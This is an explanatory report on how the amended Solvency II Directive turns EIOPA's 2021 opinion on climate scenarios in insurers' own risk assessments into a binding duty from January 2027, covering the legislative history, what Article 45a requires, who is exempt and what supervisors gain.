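# Codifying climate scenario analysis in the amended Solvency II Directive, and what it suggests for frontier AI risk duties

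## Solvency II, insurers' own risk assessments and the levels of EU rules

Solvency II is the European Union's set of prudential rules for insurers, meant to ensure that they can pay the claims they owe. It is based on the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) and has applied since January 2016. "Insurer" here includes reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends Solvency II from 30 January 2027. Among many other changes, it requires insurers with a material exposure to climate change to test their business against long-term climate scenarios. Until then, the tests are only a supervisory expectation. This move from expectation to law may also be a useful model for phasing in risk assessment duties for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

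National authorities supervise the insurers in their own countries. An insurer licensed in one member state can sell in the others, so customers often depend on a supervisor in another country, and the rules have to mean roughly the same thing everywhere. Much of the work of keeping them consistent falls to the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) in Frankfurt, which advises on EU insurance rules and coordinates the national supervisors.

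### A capital requirement that looks one year ahead

An insurer takes premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. Solvency II requires it to set aside technical provisions for the claims it expects and to hold own funds on top of these to absorb unexpected losses. The Solvency Capital Requirement determines how large the own funds must be. Article 101(3) defines it as the Value-at-Risk of an insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. If L is the loss of own funds over the next twelve months, the requirement is the amount for which P(L > requirement) = 0.005. An insurer that just meets it should therefore lose more than its own funds about once in 200 years. Insurers calculate the requirement with a standard formula or with an internal model that their supervisor has approved.

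The capital requirement reflects a loss twenty years away only to the extent that events in the next twelve months change what the insurer's assets and liabilities are worth today. An insurer might have many one-year policies on houses along a low coast. The sea will not rise much before those policies expire, and at each renewal the insurer can charge more or withdraw. Its capital requirement may be accurate for the next year without showing whether the company will still have a coastal business in 2050. EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) gives a similar example of places that have no flood risk today but will develop one as the sea rises. EIOPA also warned insurers against deciding too early that physical damage is no concern because reinsurance currently covers it. Reinsurers may raise their prices or stop offering the cover.

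In recital 31 of the amending directive, EU lawmakers wrote that some risks, such as climate change, fit badly into the capital requirement because they are hard to quantify or emerge over a longer period than the one used to calibrate it. They placed such risks in the insurer's own risk assessment rather than lengthening the requirement's one-year horizon.

EIOPA took "short-term" climate change to mean the next 5 to 10 years, mid-term to mean 30 years and long-term to mean 80 years. Insurers' own risk assessments commonly looked only 3 to 5 years ahead, so they mostly did not cover even the short term.

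Climate change does not escape the one-year requirement altogether. EIOPA's claim was that the requirement cannot capture it *fully*, and the reason becomes clearer once one separates the two forms of climate risk:

- **Physical risk** comes from the physical effects of a changing climate. It may be acute, as with storms, floods and wildfires, or chronic, as with rising seas and higher average temperatures.
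- **Transition risk** comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, through new policies, lawsuits, new technology, and changes in what customers and investors want.

Physical and transition risks can both cost an insurer money within a year. Climate change already affects the frequency and severity of extreme weather, a government can introduce a carbon tax at short notice, and investors can mark down coal and oil companies long before coal and oil use ends. The losses that a one-year measure misses are mostly slow ones, such as the gradual loss of insurable property or of a customer base in carbon-intensive industries.

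### The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment

Article 45 of the 2009 directive requires every insurer to conduct an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The insurer works out its overall solvency needs, given its particular risks, approved risk limits and business strategy. It also checks that it continuously meets the capital requirement and the rules on technical provisions, and assesses how far its own risks depart from the assumptions behind the capital requirement. The standard formula for calculating that requirement may not fit an insurer with an unusual business.

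The important provision for climate risk is Article 45(2), which requires an insurer to have processes for properly identifying and assessing the risks it faces in the short and long term, including risks it does not face yet but could. These processes must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its risks. The insurer chooses its own methods but must demonstrate them. In its ORSA guidelines, published in the *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), EIOPA explained that it had concentrated on what the assessment should achieve and left insurers to decide how to carry it out, since the result is the company's own view of its risks.

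The insurer's board approves the results of the ORSA. Solvency II calls the board the "administrative, management or supervisory body", because company law differs between member states, and Article 40 makes it ultimately responsible for compliance with the rules. Under EIOPA's guidelines, the board steers how staff carry out the ORSA, challenges the results and approves the written policy behind it. Relevant staff receive the conclusions after the board has approved the results. Under the same guidelines, the insurer takes the results into account when it manages its capital, plans its business and designs products.

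Insurers must report the results to their national supervisor, the main reader outside the company. The public does not see this report, but insurers publish a separate one on their solvency and financial condition.

A bad result in the ORSA does not by itself require an insurer to hold more capital. Article 45(7) rules out using the assessment to calculate a capital requirement, and supervisors can adjust the Solvency Capital Requirement only under other articles, such as Article 37 on capital add-ons, which has its own conditions. An insurer that finds that 3°C of warming would ruin its property business by 2060 must report this to its supervisor and, under Article 45(4), take it into account in its strategic decisions. Insurers therefore have less reason to play down bad results than they would if each one raised their capital requirement, but a careless assessment also carries no automatic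 penalty.

### The general duty came before climate scenarios

The 2009 version of Article 45 neither mentions climate nor excludes it. Article 44(2) requires the risk-management system to cover risks that the capital requirement leaves out or only partly includes, and Article 45(2) includes long-term risks. So from 2016, insurers had a legal duty to assess climate risk if it could seriously damage their business, just as they did for a pandemic or a collapse in interest rates.

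This duty covers only material risks. EIOPA explained that a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the information, which for the ORSA means the board and the relevant staff. An insurer may conclude that a risk is not material to it, and a supervisor may ask how it reached that conclusion.

Scenario analysis was not new in 2021 either. EIOPA's 2015 guidelines had already asked insurers to put their material risks, where appropriate, through a wide enough range of stress tests or scenario analyses. A scenario is an assumed course of events, not a forecast, that a company uses to test its business. A climate scenario assumes a path of warming and of climate policy. EIOPA accepted simpler methods and less precision for long-term climate scenarios than for the calculations that show whether an insurer has enough capital today, because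 the scenarios are meant to test whether a strategy holds up under different futures.

Some respondents to the consultation on these guidelines objected that EU law did not prescribe such tests. EIOPA conceded that Article 45 did not expressly set out every requirement, but argued that the tests followed from the article's purpose. It reasoned that an insurer cannot plan for possible developments without analysing them, or be sure it is prepared if it leaves out the very unfavourable ones.

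The same disagreement arose again over climate. In its cost-benefit analysis of the 2021 opinion, EIOPA maintained that it was only confirming and clarifying existing law, since insurers already had to identify and assess all their material risks. Lieve Lowet, a consultant and lobbyist on EU affairs, disagreed in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA* (2022). The European Commission had by then proposed a new Article 45a on climate scenarios, and Lowet reasoned that if the duty required a new article, it was not yet part of Solvency II.

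Each side is right about a different duty. Article 45(2) covers risks of every kind, so it already covered whether climate change is a material risk to a given insurer, and to that extent Lowet's argument goes too far. But the 2009 text does not oblige insurers to run two scenarios, look decades ahead or use particular temperatures. It leaves those choices of method to the insurer. The trade association Insurance Europe defended this freedom in *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements*, arguing that insurers should decide whether to run forward-looking climate analyses. A supervisor relying on the old text therefore had a strong basis for asking why an insurer thought climate change immaterial, but a weaker basis for insisting on a specific test.

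### Levels 1, 2 and 3

EU financial rules come in three tiers, which the table sets out for insurance. The EIOPA opinion has its own row because it has less formal force than a guideline.

| Tier | Instrument | Who makes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Directive, such as Solvency II | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binds member states, which write it into the national law that insurers must follow |
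| Level 2 | Delegated regulation | Commission | Binds insurers directly |
| Level 2 | Technical standard | EIOPA drafts it, the Commission adopts it | Binding detail on points that Level 1 specifies |
| Level 3 | Guideline | EIOPA | Supervisors comply or explain why they do not |
| Soft law outside the guidelines | Opinion | EIOPA | Sets expectations for supervisors, with no formal duty to comply or explain |

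Transposition means writing a directive into national law. At Level 2, the Commission has kept nearly all the Solvency II rules in Delegated Regulation 2015/35, and recital 55 of the amending directive maintains that arrangement. Each level depends on the one above. The Commission can adopt binding detail only where Parliament and the Council have given it the power, and EIOPA's guidelines are meant to help supervisors apply existing rules.

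"Comply or explain" applies to national supervisors. After EIOPA issues a guideline, each supervisor has two months to confirm that it complies or intends to comply, or to explain why not. If a supervisor does not comply, EIOPA publishes that fact and reports it to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The ORSA guidelines are formally addressed to supervisors, even though they often say what "the undertaking should" do ("undertaking" is the directive's term for an insurer).

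Level 3 guidelines matter more in practice than their rank suggests. In 2026 EIOPA proposed to shorten 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including the ORSA set. This would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines, or 28%, from 30 January 2027, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026). EIOPA argued that the revised framework had made some of them redundant and that others described what supervisors now do anyway. *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2026) responds to the second argument that supervisors may follow a practice consistently because the guideline exists, and that the practice may lapse as staff change and memories fade.

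One of the association's examples was a guideline under which supervisors must raise serious concerns early when an insurer seeks approval for an internal model. The directive obliges supervisors to cooperate, but the association argued that without the guideline they would have no explicit obligation to object promptly, and an insurer could spend heavily on a model before learning that it was unacceptable. This concern is plausible, but the association offered no measurements of how practice changes after a guideline is deleted. It objected to cuts in other sets of guidelines and did not contest those to the ORSA guidelines.

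### What an EIOPA opinion can and cannot do

EIOPA issued its 2021 opinion on climate scenarios under Article 29 of its founding regulation, which tasks it with building a common supervisory culture. It issues guidelines under Article 16. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and mostly describes what they should expect insurers to do. An insurer does not break any rule by ignoring it.

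EIOPA's later application guidance, 140 pages of worked examples for climate scenarios, has even weaker status. Lowet noted that it is neither an Article 16 guideline nor, according to EIOPA, a formal tool for aligning supervisors with one another. Insurers can choose whether to follow it.

An opinion can direct how supervisors use powers they already hold. Article 41(5) of the 2009 directive requires that supervisors have the power to make an insurer improve its system of governance so that it complies with Articles 42 to 49, which include Article 45 on the ORSA. So a supervisor who has read the opinion and finds a paragraph of generalities about the climate in an insurer's ORSA report can conclude that the insurer has not properly assessed a long-term risk, and require it to do better. The legal basis for that demand is the directive, even though the supervisor's idea of a proper assessment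 came from the opinion.

EIOPA also announced that, two years after publishing the opinion, it would begin monitoring how supervisors applied it. In *EIOPA opinion*, the actuaries Clarke and Lehane (2021) told insurers that this plan would probably put them under pressure to bring climate risk into the ORSA in 2021 and 2022, well before the monitoring began.

In Luxembourg, for example, the insurance supervisor, the Commissariat aux Assurances, followed up EIOPA's opinion with an information note to insurers. According to the summary in Mondaq's *ESG in the insurance sector*, the supervisor expected the next ORSA reports to cover climate in more depth, and they *must* contain specific stress tests with a long-term view. The supervisor asked insurers to prepare, since they might have to adapt their actuarial projection models and find the technical expertise. No article of Solvency II in force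 at the time required a climate stress test, but the note came from the authority that reads the ORSA and can order improvements, so an insurer that disagreed would have had to argue the point with its own supervisor.

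## From the 2021 supervisory opinion to the 2025 directive

Luxembourg's information note was based on an EIOPA opinion that was not binding on insurers. The Commission proposed a binding duty about five months after that opinion and more than ten months before EIOPA published its guidance on it. The dates therefore only partly fit the simplest account, in which EIOPA added guidance to its opinion and lawmakers then turned the tested practice into law.

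### Advice to the Commission, 2019 and 2020

EIOPA had already advised on climate risk in September 2019, when it sent the Commission a requested opinion on sustainability within Solvency II. EIOPA advised insurers to deal with climate risks beyond the one-year horizon through their governance, risk management and ORSA, with scenario analysis as one of the tools. The opinion was only advice, which the Commission was free to ignore.

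In December 2019 the Commission published its plan for the European Green Deal, the EU's strategy for reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The Commission promised in the plan to better integrate climate and environmental risks into the EU's prudential rules. This promise gave it a political reason to act on insurers, which it could do through a review of Solvency II that had already begun.

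The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)581* (2021) explains that the law required the Commission to review the main parts of Solvency II, especially the capital requirements and the valuation of long-term liabilities, in light of the first five years. The Commission asked EIOPA for advice in February 2019 and received it on 17 December 2020. It also ran a public consultation from July to October 2020, which drew 73 responses, 56% of them from the insurance industry.

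The pensions magazine IPE reported in 2023 that the Commission had drawn on a separate EIOPA opinion for the duty to run climate scenarios. This was probably the opinion of April 2021, because in both that opinion and the directive an insurer first assesses the materiality of its climate risks, and then runs at least two long-term scenarios on either side of 2°C of warming.

### From opinion to proposal in five months

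EIOPA published that opinion on 19 April 2021. It said it did so because only a minority of insurers used scenarios to assess climate risk in the ORSA, and those that did usually looked only a short way ahead. EIOPA also wrote that methods were still developing and that insurers needed to gain experience, so it expected their analyses to become more sophisticated over time.

Two days later the Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1256, a binding Level 2 act that has applied since 2 August 2022. It requires insurers to cover sustainability risks in their risk management, include them when assessing their overall solvency needs in the ORSA, and consider them when investing. It does not require climate scenarios. The Commission had been preparing the regulation since its 2018 action plan on sustainable finance, so it was not a response to the opinion.

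On 6 July 2021, eleven weeks after the opinion, the Commission published its strategy for financing the transition to a sustainable economy. In it, the Commission committed to proposing changes to Solvency II that would require climate scenario analysis, as EU lawmakers later noted in recital 7 of the amending directive. The strategy itself created no duties for insurers.

The formal proposal, COM(2021) 581, followed on 22 September 2021. It too had no legal force until Parliament and the Council adopted it, but it contained a complete draft of Article 45a on climate scenarios. The trade publication InsuranceERM had seen a discussion document in advance. According to its *European Commission to mandate climate scenario analysis in Solvency II* (2021), larger EU insurers already had to run climate scenarios and stress tests, and the new article would extend this requirement to most of the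 industry.

Article 45a was a small part of a large package. The Commission's impact assessment covered five problems, one of which combined sustainability risks with the obstacles to long-term investment in shares. The main trade-off was between releasing insurers' capital and protecting policyholders. The Commission estimated that its preferred options would release up to €90 billion in the short term. It justified the scenario duty only briefly, as a contribution to the July strategy, which aimed to make sustainability a normal consideration throughout the financial system.

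The history of the impact assessment also suggests that the Commission worked alongside EIOPA rather than waiting for it. The Commission sent the assessment to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such documents, on 19 March 2021, a month before EIOPA issued its opinion. The board approved the assessment on 23 April, four days after the opinion came out, and the Commission then revised it in response to the board's comments. The climate article may have entered the package before or after March. Either way, the Commission could have known roughly what EIOPA intended, because EIOPA had been consulting on a draft since October 2020, but it could not have known how the final opinion would work in practice.

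### Guidance arrives in August 2022

EIOPA published its application guidance in August 2022, the month the delegated regulation began to apply. The guidance contains case studies for the materiality assessment and the scenarios. Lowet reported that EIOPA wanted to lower the cost of this work, especially for small and mid-sized insurers.

By then the Commission had proposed to exempt the smallest and least risky insurers from running scenarios. These insurers would still have had to assess whether climate change was material to them, so the first half of the guidance remained useful for complying with the future law. They would have needed the second half only if they chose to run scenarios anyway.

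### Council and Parliament

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the European Parliament each settle a position before they negotiate. These positions have no legal force.

The Council agreed its position on 17 June 2022, after less than nine months (Agence Europe, *EU Member States agrees position on revision of 'Solvency II' Directive*, 2022). Ministers justified the package as a whole, saying that insurers can finance European companies and the green and digital transitions, and that the review would make the industry more resilient.

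Climate was more contentious in Parliament. Markus Ferber, the German conservative in charge of the file, proposed removing climate risk from the text. According to Agence Europe's *EU Finance Ministers expected to adopt their position on Solvency II reform*, this surprised colleagues to his left when the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs discussed his draft on 13 June 2022. Gilles Boyer, a French liberal, argued that the subject deserved more than a study by EIOPA. Ferber replied that he did not oppose taking climate risk into account.

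The scenario duty survived, perhaps partly because the industry did not oppose it. In December 2022, Insurance Europe (2022) supported the Commission's plan to introduce climate scenario analysis into the ORSA. According to IPE, the committee adopted its report in July 2023 by 55 votes to 3, with one abstention.

The committee also added a duty that the Commission had not proposed. Insurers would have to draw up plans with quantifiable targets for environmental, social and governance risks, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2023). The campaign group ShareAction called these "mandatory transition plans" and linked them to the banking rules that the EU was then negotiating. In *European Parliament's Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee adopts position on Solvency II*, it urged members to vote for the plans and supported the scenario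 analysis, which it said the Commission had initially proposed.

Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2023. According to the official press release, as summarised in the law firm Arthur Cox's *European Council and Parliament agree amendments to Solvency II and IRRD*, the deal would increase long-term investment in European businesses, especially for the green transition and the recovery from the pandemic, and reduce administrative work for small insurers. On 24 January 2024 the Council promised in a letter to approve the agreed text if Parliament adopted it, according to the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2024). Parliament did so on 23 April 2024 by 549 votes to 56, with 9 abstentions (Parltrack).

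Legal linguists then finalised the text, the Council adopted it on 5 November 2024, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 27 November. The EU published the directive on 8 January 2025, and it entered into force twenty days later. Insurers still had no new duties at that point, because member states have until 29 January 2027 to transpose the directive and must apply the resulting national law from the following day.

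### What changed in negotiation

Article 45a is nearly the same in the European Commission's (2021) draft and in the text the European Union published more than three years later. Most of the new material is in other articles.

| Subject | Proposal of September 2021 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality assessment | Every insurer | Unchanged |
| Lower scenario | Warming stays below 2°C | Unchanged |
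| Higher scenario | Warming of 2°C or more | Warming "significantly higher" than 2°C |
| Analysis of the effect on the business | At least every three years | Unchanged |
| Review of the scenarios | At least every three years | The same, and insurers must consider how well earlier tools and principles performed |
| Exempt from scenarios | "Low-risk profile undertakings" | "Small and non-complex undertakings" |
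| Public statement on whether climate exposure is material | None | Required in the report on solvency and financial condition (Article 51) |
| Plans with quantifiable targets for sustainability risks | None | Required (Article 44) |

Under the Commission's wording, an insurer could have met the requirement by testing its business at 1.9°C and 2.0°C, even though the two scenarios would have given almost the same results. The adopted wording rules this out by requiring a "significantly higher" temperature in the second scenario, but lawmakers did not say how many degrees that means. IPE already described the second scenario in these words when it covered the committee's vote in July 2023, so the change predates the final negotiations.

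Lawmakers left a similar gap by not specifying how many years "long-term" means in the adopted Article 45a. The environmental law charity ClientEarth (2022) had suggested that the directive could require scenarios of at least 30 years, which would cover the planned transition to net zero by 2050. It pointed out that the British supervisor already expected such analysis to extend decades ahead.

The Commission deliberately left sustainability disclosures out of its proposal because it had just proposed a separate directive on corporate sustainability reporting and wanted to avoid duplication. Lawmakers added some anyway, so the public will at least learn whether an insurer considers itself materially exposed to climate change and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action.

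The largest addition, the duty to draw up sustainability risk plans, came through Parliament and had no counterpart in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers left much of its detail to technical standards, which the Commission has since shelved. Article 45a, by contrast, can apply without such standards.

### Lawmakers did not wait for results

The EU does not appear to have used the opinion as a trial for the law, since that would have required reviewing the results before deciding. EIOPA's monitoring was not due to start until April 2023. By then the Commission's proposal was nineteen months old and the Council had held a settled position for ten months, although Parliament's committee had yet to vote.

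EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) is dated 23 July 2025, almost six months after the directive entered into force. It reports significant progress in bringing climate risks into the ORSA, along with continuing problems of quality and comparability.

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the scenario duty in recitals 6, 7 and 31: the Green Deal, the Commission's July 2021 strategy, and the poor fit between climate risk and a one-year capital requirement. They did not mention the supervisory opinion in these recitals, or what insurers had done in response to it.

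Lawmakers may still have learned something informally. National supervisors were reading ORSA reports throughout the negotiations, and insurers and campaign groups could tell negotiators what was difficult. The exact effect of these contacts is hard to trace, but if it had been large, Article 45a would probably have changed more. The changes were a firmer adverb, a renamed exemption and one sentence about learning from earlier scenarios.

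The story of opinion, guidance and law better describes what insurers faced. They had a supervisory expectation from April 2021. General binding rules on sustainability risks and detailed worked examples followed in August 2022, and a specific legal duty will apply from January 2027. This gives insurers a long period to practise before the duty begins. But from September 2021 they knew a binding version was probably coming, so it is difficult to credit their later progress to the opinion alone.

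EIOPA had chosen a flexible approach because methods were immature, and a law that fixed a particular model or dataset in 2021 could have become outdated. Article 45a reduces that risk by setting a minimum number of scenarios, a temperature boundary and a maximum interval, and leaving the modelling to the insurer. The Commission could therefore propose it without knowing which methods would prove best. It had less basis for judging whether a legal duty was needed, since that depended partly on how many insurers would have followed the opinion without one.

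### Five years and nine months

Five years, nine months and eleven days separate the opinion of 19 April 2021 from the first day of application, 30 January 2027. The table divides this period into four stages.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion to proposal | 19 April 2021 to 22 September 2021 | 5 months | 7% |
| Proposal to Parliament's vote | 22 September 2021 to 23 April 2024 | 2 years 7 months | 45% |
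| Vote to publication | 23 April 2024 to 8 January 2025 | 8½ months | 12% |
| Publication to application | 8 January 2025 to 30 January 2027 | 2 years 1 month | 36% |

Negotiation was the longest stage, and most of it passed before Parliament and the Council began their final talks. Parliament's committee tabled its report 22 months after the proposal, and the deal followed within five months. Disagreement over climate scenarios can explain little of this time, because few words of Article 45a changed. The article had to wait for agreement on the rest of the package, including capital requirements, the valuation of long-term liabilities and the supervision of cross-border insurers.

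The second-longest stage is the time allowed for member states to write the directive into national law and for insurers to prepare. *The EU's Solvency II proposal*, which the consultancy Deloitte wrote soon after the Commission published its plans, forecast that the changes would enter into force in 2023 or 2024 and apply 18 months later, by the middle of 2026 at the latest. The directive entered into force four weeks later than the forecast allowed. Most of the remaining delay arose because lawmakers set a transposition period of two years.

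The time it took to reach a binding scenario duty also depends on the starting point. It took about seven years and four months from EIOPA's first opinion on sustainability in September 2019, and five years and four months from the Commission's proposal, when insurers could first read the text of the duty.

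## What the directive requires on climate scenarios and who is exempt

Article 45a of the amended Solvency II Directive requires insurers to assess whether climate change could materially affect them. If it could, they must choose at least two long-term climate scenarios, analyse how each would affect their business, and review the scenarios at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers must make the initial assessment but do not have to use scenarios.

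### Deciding whether climate change is material

Paragraph 1 of Article 45a applies to every insurer under Solvency II. The insurer must assess whether it has any material exposure to climate change risks and "demonstrate the materiality of its exposure" in its ORSA. This wording is awkward for an insurer that finds no material exposure to demonstrate. EIOPA's 2021 opinion is clearer that such an insurer should explain how it reached its conclusion. Supervisors will probably read paragraph 1 the same way, since they could not otherwise check the decision on which the remaining duties depend.

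An insurer of any size that finds no material exposure does not have to run the climate scenarios. The directive does not define "material" for climate risk or set a threshold, such as a share of premiums from flood zones, so insurers have to rely on the general Solvency II test of what could influence the board's decisions.

EIOPA suggested that insurers combine qualitative and quantitative analysis. In the qualitative part, the insurer considers how climate change might affect each risk category it already uses. In the quantitative part, it measures its exposure, for example from the location of the buildings it insures or the carbon footprint of its investments. It can then place each risk on a grid of probability and impact, with a separate grid for each time horizon.

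EIOPA's annexes list many examples for the qualitative part. A property insurer might face more hail and flood claims, hold bonds issued by towns that extreme weather has damaged, or depend on a reinsurer that cannot pay after a run of disasters. A life insurer cannot dismiss climate change just because it sells no property insurance, since heatwaves may raise its death claims and it may own buildings that lose value when a government tightens energy rules.

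### Choosing the scenarios

Under paragraph 2, an insurer with a material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming remains below 2°C and one in which it is "significantly higher" than 2°C. The insurer can build its own scenarios or adapt published ones, such as those first released in June 2020 by the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. Published scenarios save work, but EIOPA warned that they do not contain everything an insurer needs. Someone still has to translate a temperature path into floods in a particular region, or a carbon price into losses on a particular company's bonds.

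Paragraph 2 specifies neither the baseline for measuring warming nor the year in which warming must reach the stated level. The baseline is easy to infer from the Paris Agreement, which measures its 2°C limit from pre-industrial temperatures. The missing year matters more, because a path that reaches 4°C in 2100 may be only a few tenths of a degree above 2°C in 2050. An insurer that ends its analysis in 2050 could therefore adopt a very hot scenario but test little of the extra warming. For the cooler scenario, the word "remains" seems to rule out a path on which warming exceeds 2°C for a few decades and then falls back.

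Some of the climate tests that insurers ran before the opinion would not meet paragraph 2. EIOPA collected examples from insurers' 2019 ORSAs. One insurer raised its loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, by 5% a year in the lines of business that climate change affects. Another assumed four European windstorms in one year, with no reinsurance left for the fourth. These are reasonable stress tests, but neither is linked to a level of global warming. Another insurer came closer to meeting paragraph 2 by testing its investments at 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C, but its test ran only from 2018 to 2033, and 15 years may be too short to count as long-term.

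### Analysing the effects and reviewing the scenarios

Paragraph 3 requires the ORSA to contain, at regular intervals, an analysis of how the scenarios would affect the business. Paragraph 4 requires the insurer to review the scenarios and update them where necessary. Insurers must do both at least every three years. In the analysis, an insurer might estimate how many homes it could still cover profitably in a much warmer 2050. Paragraph 4 also requires insurers to consider how well their earlier tools and principles performed, so in the review an insurer might find that its flood model has predicted recent claims badly and replace it.

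The interval between analyses must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the climate risks in the business, so three years may be too long for some insurers. A supervisor could argue, for example, that a company insuring mostly coastal property should repeat the analysis more often. A large insurer with modest exposure could reasonably wait longer than a smaller one that insures many houses on a flood plain.

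EIOPA's opinion allowed insurers to update the scenarios and the analysis less than once a year if they could show that no new material exposures had arisen, and it set no maximum interval between updates. The actuarial consultancy Milliman (2021) identified the section on lower precision and frequency as the main change from the consultation draft. Lawmakers also allowed long-term analysis to be less frequent than annual, but added a maximum interval.

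Article 45a covers only climate change. Recital 95 left EIOPA free to study whether scenario analysis should extend to other environmental risks, and Article 304c required it to report by 30 June 2025 on how insurers assess their exposure to biodiversity loss.

### Climate change in the macroeconomic analysis

Even an insurer with no material exposure to climate change risk must consider climate change in another part of its ORSA. The amended Article 45(1) requires every insurer to consider and analyse the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in the economy and financial markets. Under Article 45(1a), these developments include at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, connections with other financial companies, and "climate change, pandemics, other mass-scale events and other catastrophes" that may affect insurers.

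This duty is much looser than Article 45a. It prescribes no temperatures, scenarios or time horizon, and the analysis need only be proportionate to the insurer's risks, scale and complexity. The analysis may still reveal effects that an insurer would miss by looking only at its own policies. For example, if floods hit several countries in one year, reinsurers might raise prices everywhere, including for an insurer with no flooded customers.

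A supervisor can also make a reasoned request for a deeper analysis. The insurer must then consider risks to the financial system that could affect it, including plausible unfavourable scenarios, and how its own activities could create such risks. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from this requirement. Under recital 26, supervisors should combine the results from different insurers and tell the industry what to consider in future ORSAs. A supervisor could then discover, for example, that many insurers plan to withdraw from the same coast, which no single ORSA would show.

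### The public statement on climate exposure

The ORSA report is confidential, but Article 51(1b)(e) requires an insurer to disclose one of its conclusions. In its annual report on its solvency and financial condition, the insurer must indicate whether the materiality assessment found any material exposure to climate change risks and, where relevant, whether it has put any actions in place. This statement goes in the part of the report for market professionals. The part for policyholders gives only a brief description of the insurer's risk profile, including sustainability risks.

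Insurers do not have to publish the scenarios or their results under this provision. An insurer could comply by stating that it has a material exposure and has bought more reinsurance, without revealing that its property business would lose money at 3°C. But it cannot withhold the statement on grounds of commercial secrecy. Article 53 of Solvency II lets supervisors exempt insurers from some disclosures when publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage, and the amended Article 53(4) excludes the climate statement from this exemption.

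The requirement lets the public compare insurers. If ten companies sell home insurance on the same coast and only one denies any material exposure, analysts and journalists can ask it why. The requirement may also tempt an insurer to set a high threshold for materiality, since reporting no material exposure looks better in public and removes the duty to run scenarios.

### What changed between the opinion and the law

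The table compares what EIOPA told supervisors to expect in 2021 with what the European Union requires from 30 January 2027.

| Subject | Opinion of 2021 | Amended directive |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Insurers identify material climate risks and explain a finding of no material risk | Insurers must assess their exposure and demonstrate its materiality in the ORSA |
| When scenarios are needed | For material risks, "where appropriate" | Whenever exposure is material, unless the insurer is small and non-complex |
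| Cooler scenario | Below 2°C, preferably no more than 1.5°C | Below 2°C |
| Hotter scenario | Above 2°C | Significantly above 2°C |
| Other temperature combinations | Allowed if the insurer finds them more appropriate | Only in addition to the two required scenarios |
| Short-term climate risk | Expected, alongside long-term scenarios | Not in Article 45a, but covered by Articles 44(2) and 45(2) |
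| Long-term horizon | Decades, with 80 years given as an example | Not defined |
| Frequency of analysis | Less than annual if justified | Proportionate to the climate risks, at least every three years |
| Use of numbers | Largely qualitative at first, more quantitative with experience | Not specified |
| Small insurers | Proportionate treatment, no exemption | Exempt from scenarios if they qualify |
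| Account of methods | Main methods and assumptions in the ORSA report | Not specified |
| Public disclosure | Encouraged for larger insurers | Statement on material exposure required |

Lawmakers dropped EIOPA's preference for 1.5°C, which it had justified by the EU's climate commitments. Holding warming to 1.5°C requires faster and deeper emissions cuts than holding it just below 2°C, so an insurer that uses 1.9°C as its cooler scenario may underestimate its losses on shares and bonds of carbon-intensive companies. Lawmakers also made the hotter scenario stricter, since EIOPA had asked only for warming above 2°C in its opinion.

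The opinion is still the best guide to the length of "long-term", but it is not entirely consistent. EIOPA wrote that a horizon of decades may be appropriate, but its examples put "long-term" at 80 years. An insurer that ends its scenarios in 2050 and a supervisor who wants results for 2100 can therefore both cite the opinion.

Article 45a does not cover short-term climate risk, but the amended Article 44(2) requires insurers to consider the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks, which include climate risks. The capital requirement should also follow the changing climate more closely, because Article 304c requires EIOPA to review the standard parameters for natural catastrophes at least every five years in light of the latest climate science. EIOPA must complete the first review by 29 January 2027.

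The directive is less clear about how far insurers must quantify the effects. Article 45a requires an analysis of the impact on the business, and in recital 31 lawmakers acknowledged that climate risks are difficult to quantify. An insurer new to the subject could therefore argue that a reasoned description is enough, but that argument would be weak for one that knows the address of every building it covers and already uses flood models to set its prices. The duty does not depend on a technical standard settling this point, and The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) points out that Article 45a already requires the analysis.

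### What legal force adds to a supervisor's powers

Until 30 January 2027, an insurer asked for a second climate scenario can reply that it assesses its long-term risks by another method. From that date, Article 45a requires an insurer with a material exposure to specify at least two scenarios. If it specifies only one, it breaches the national law that implements the directive, and the supervisor can order it to comply under Article 41(5).

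Disputes will therefore probably shift to whether the insurer's exposure is material. A supervisor can easily prove that a scenario is missing, but to challenge a finding of no material exposure, it has to show that the insurer's reasoning is poor. The duty to demonstrate helps the supervisor because the insurer has to produce its reasoning first.

Under Article 37, supervisors can impose a capital add-on when an insurer's governance departs significantly from the standards in the directive's section on governance, which now includes Article 45a. A bad scenario result does not raise the capital requirement. For an add-on, the governance failings must prevent the insurer from properly identifying and managing its risks, and the supervisor must conclude that other measures are unlikely to correct them in time. An insurer that refuses for years to examine a serious flood exposure might meet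 these conditions, but missing one analysis is unlikely to be enough.

The directive does not let supervisors choose the scenarios. They cannot use Article 45a to insist on a 1.5°C scenario, a particular climate model or results for 2100. For these, they still rely on the opinion, which the directive does not repeal, and on their general powers over the quality of the ORSA.

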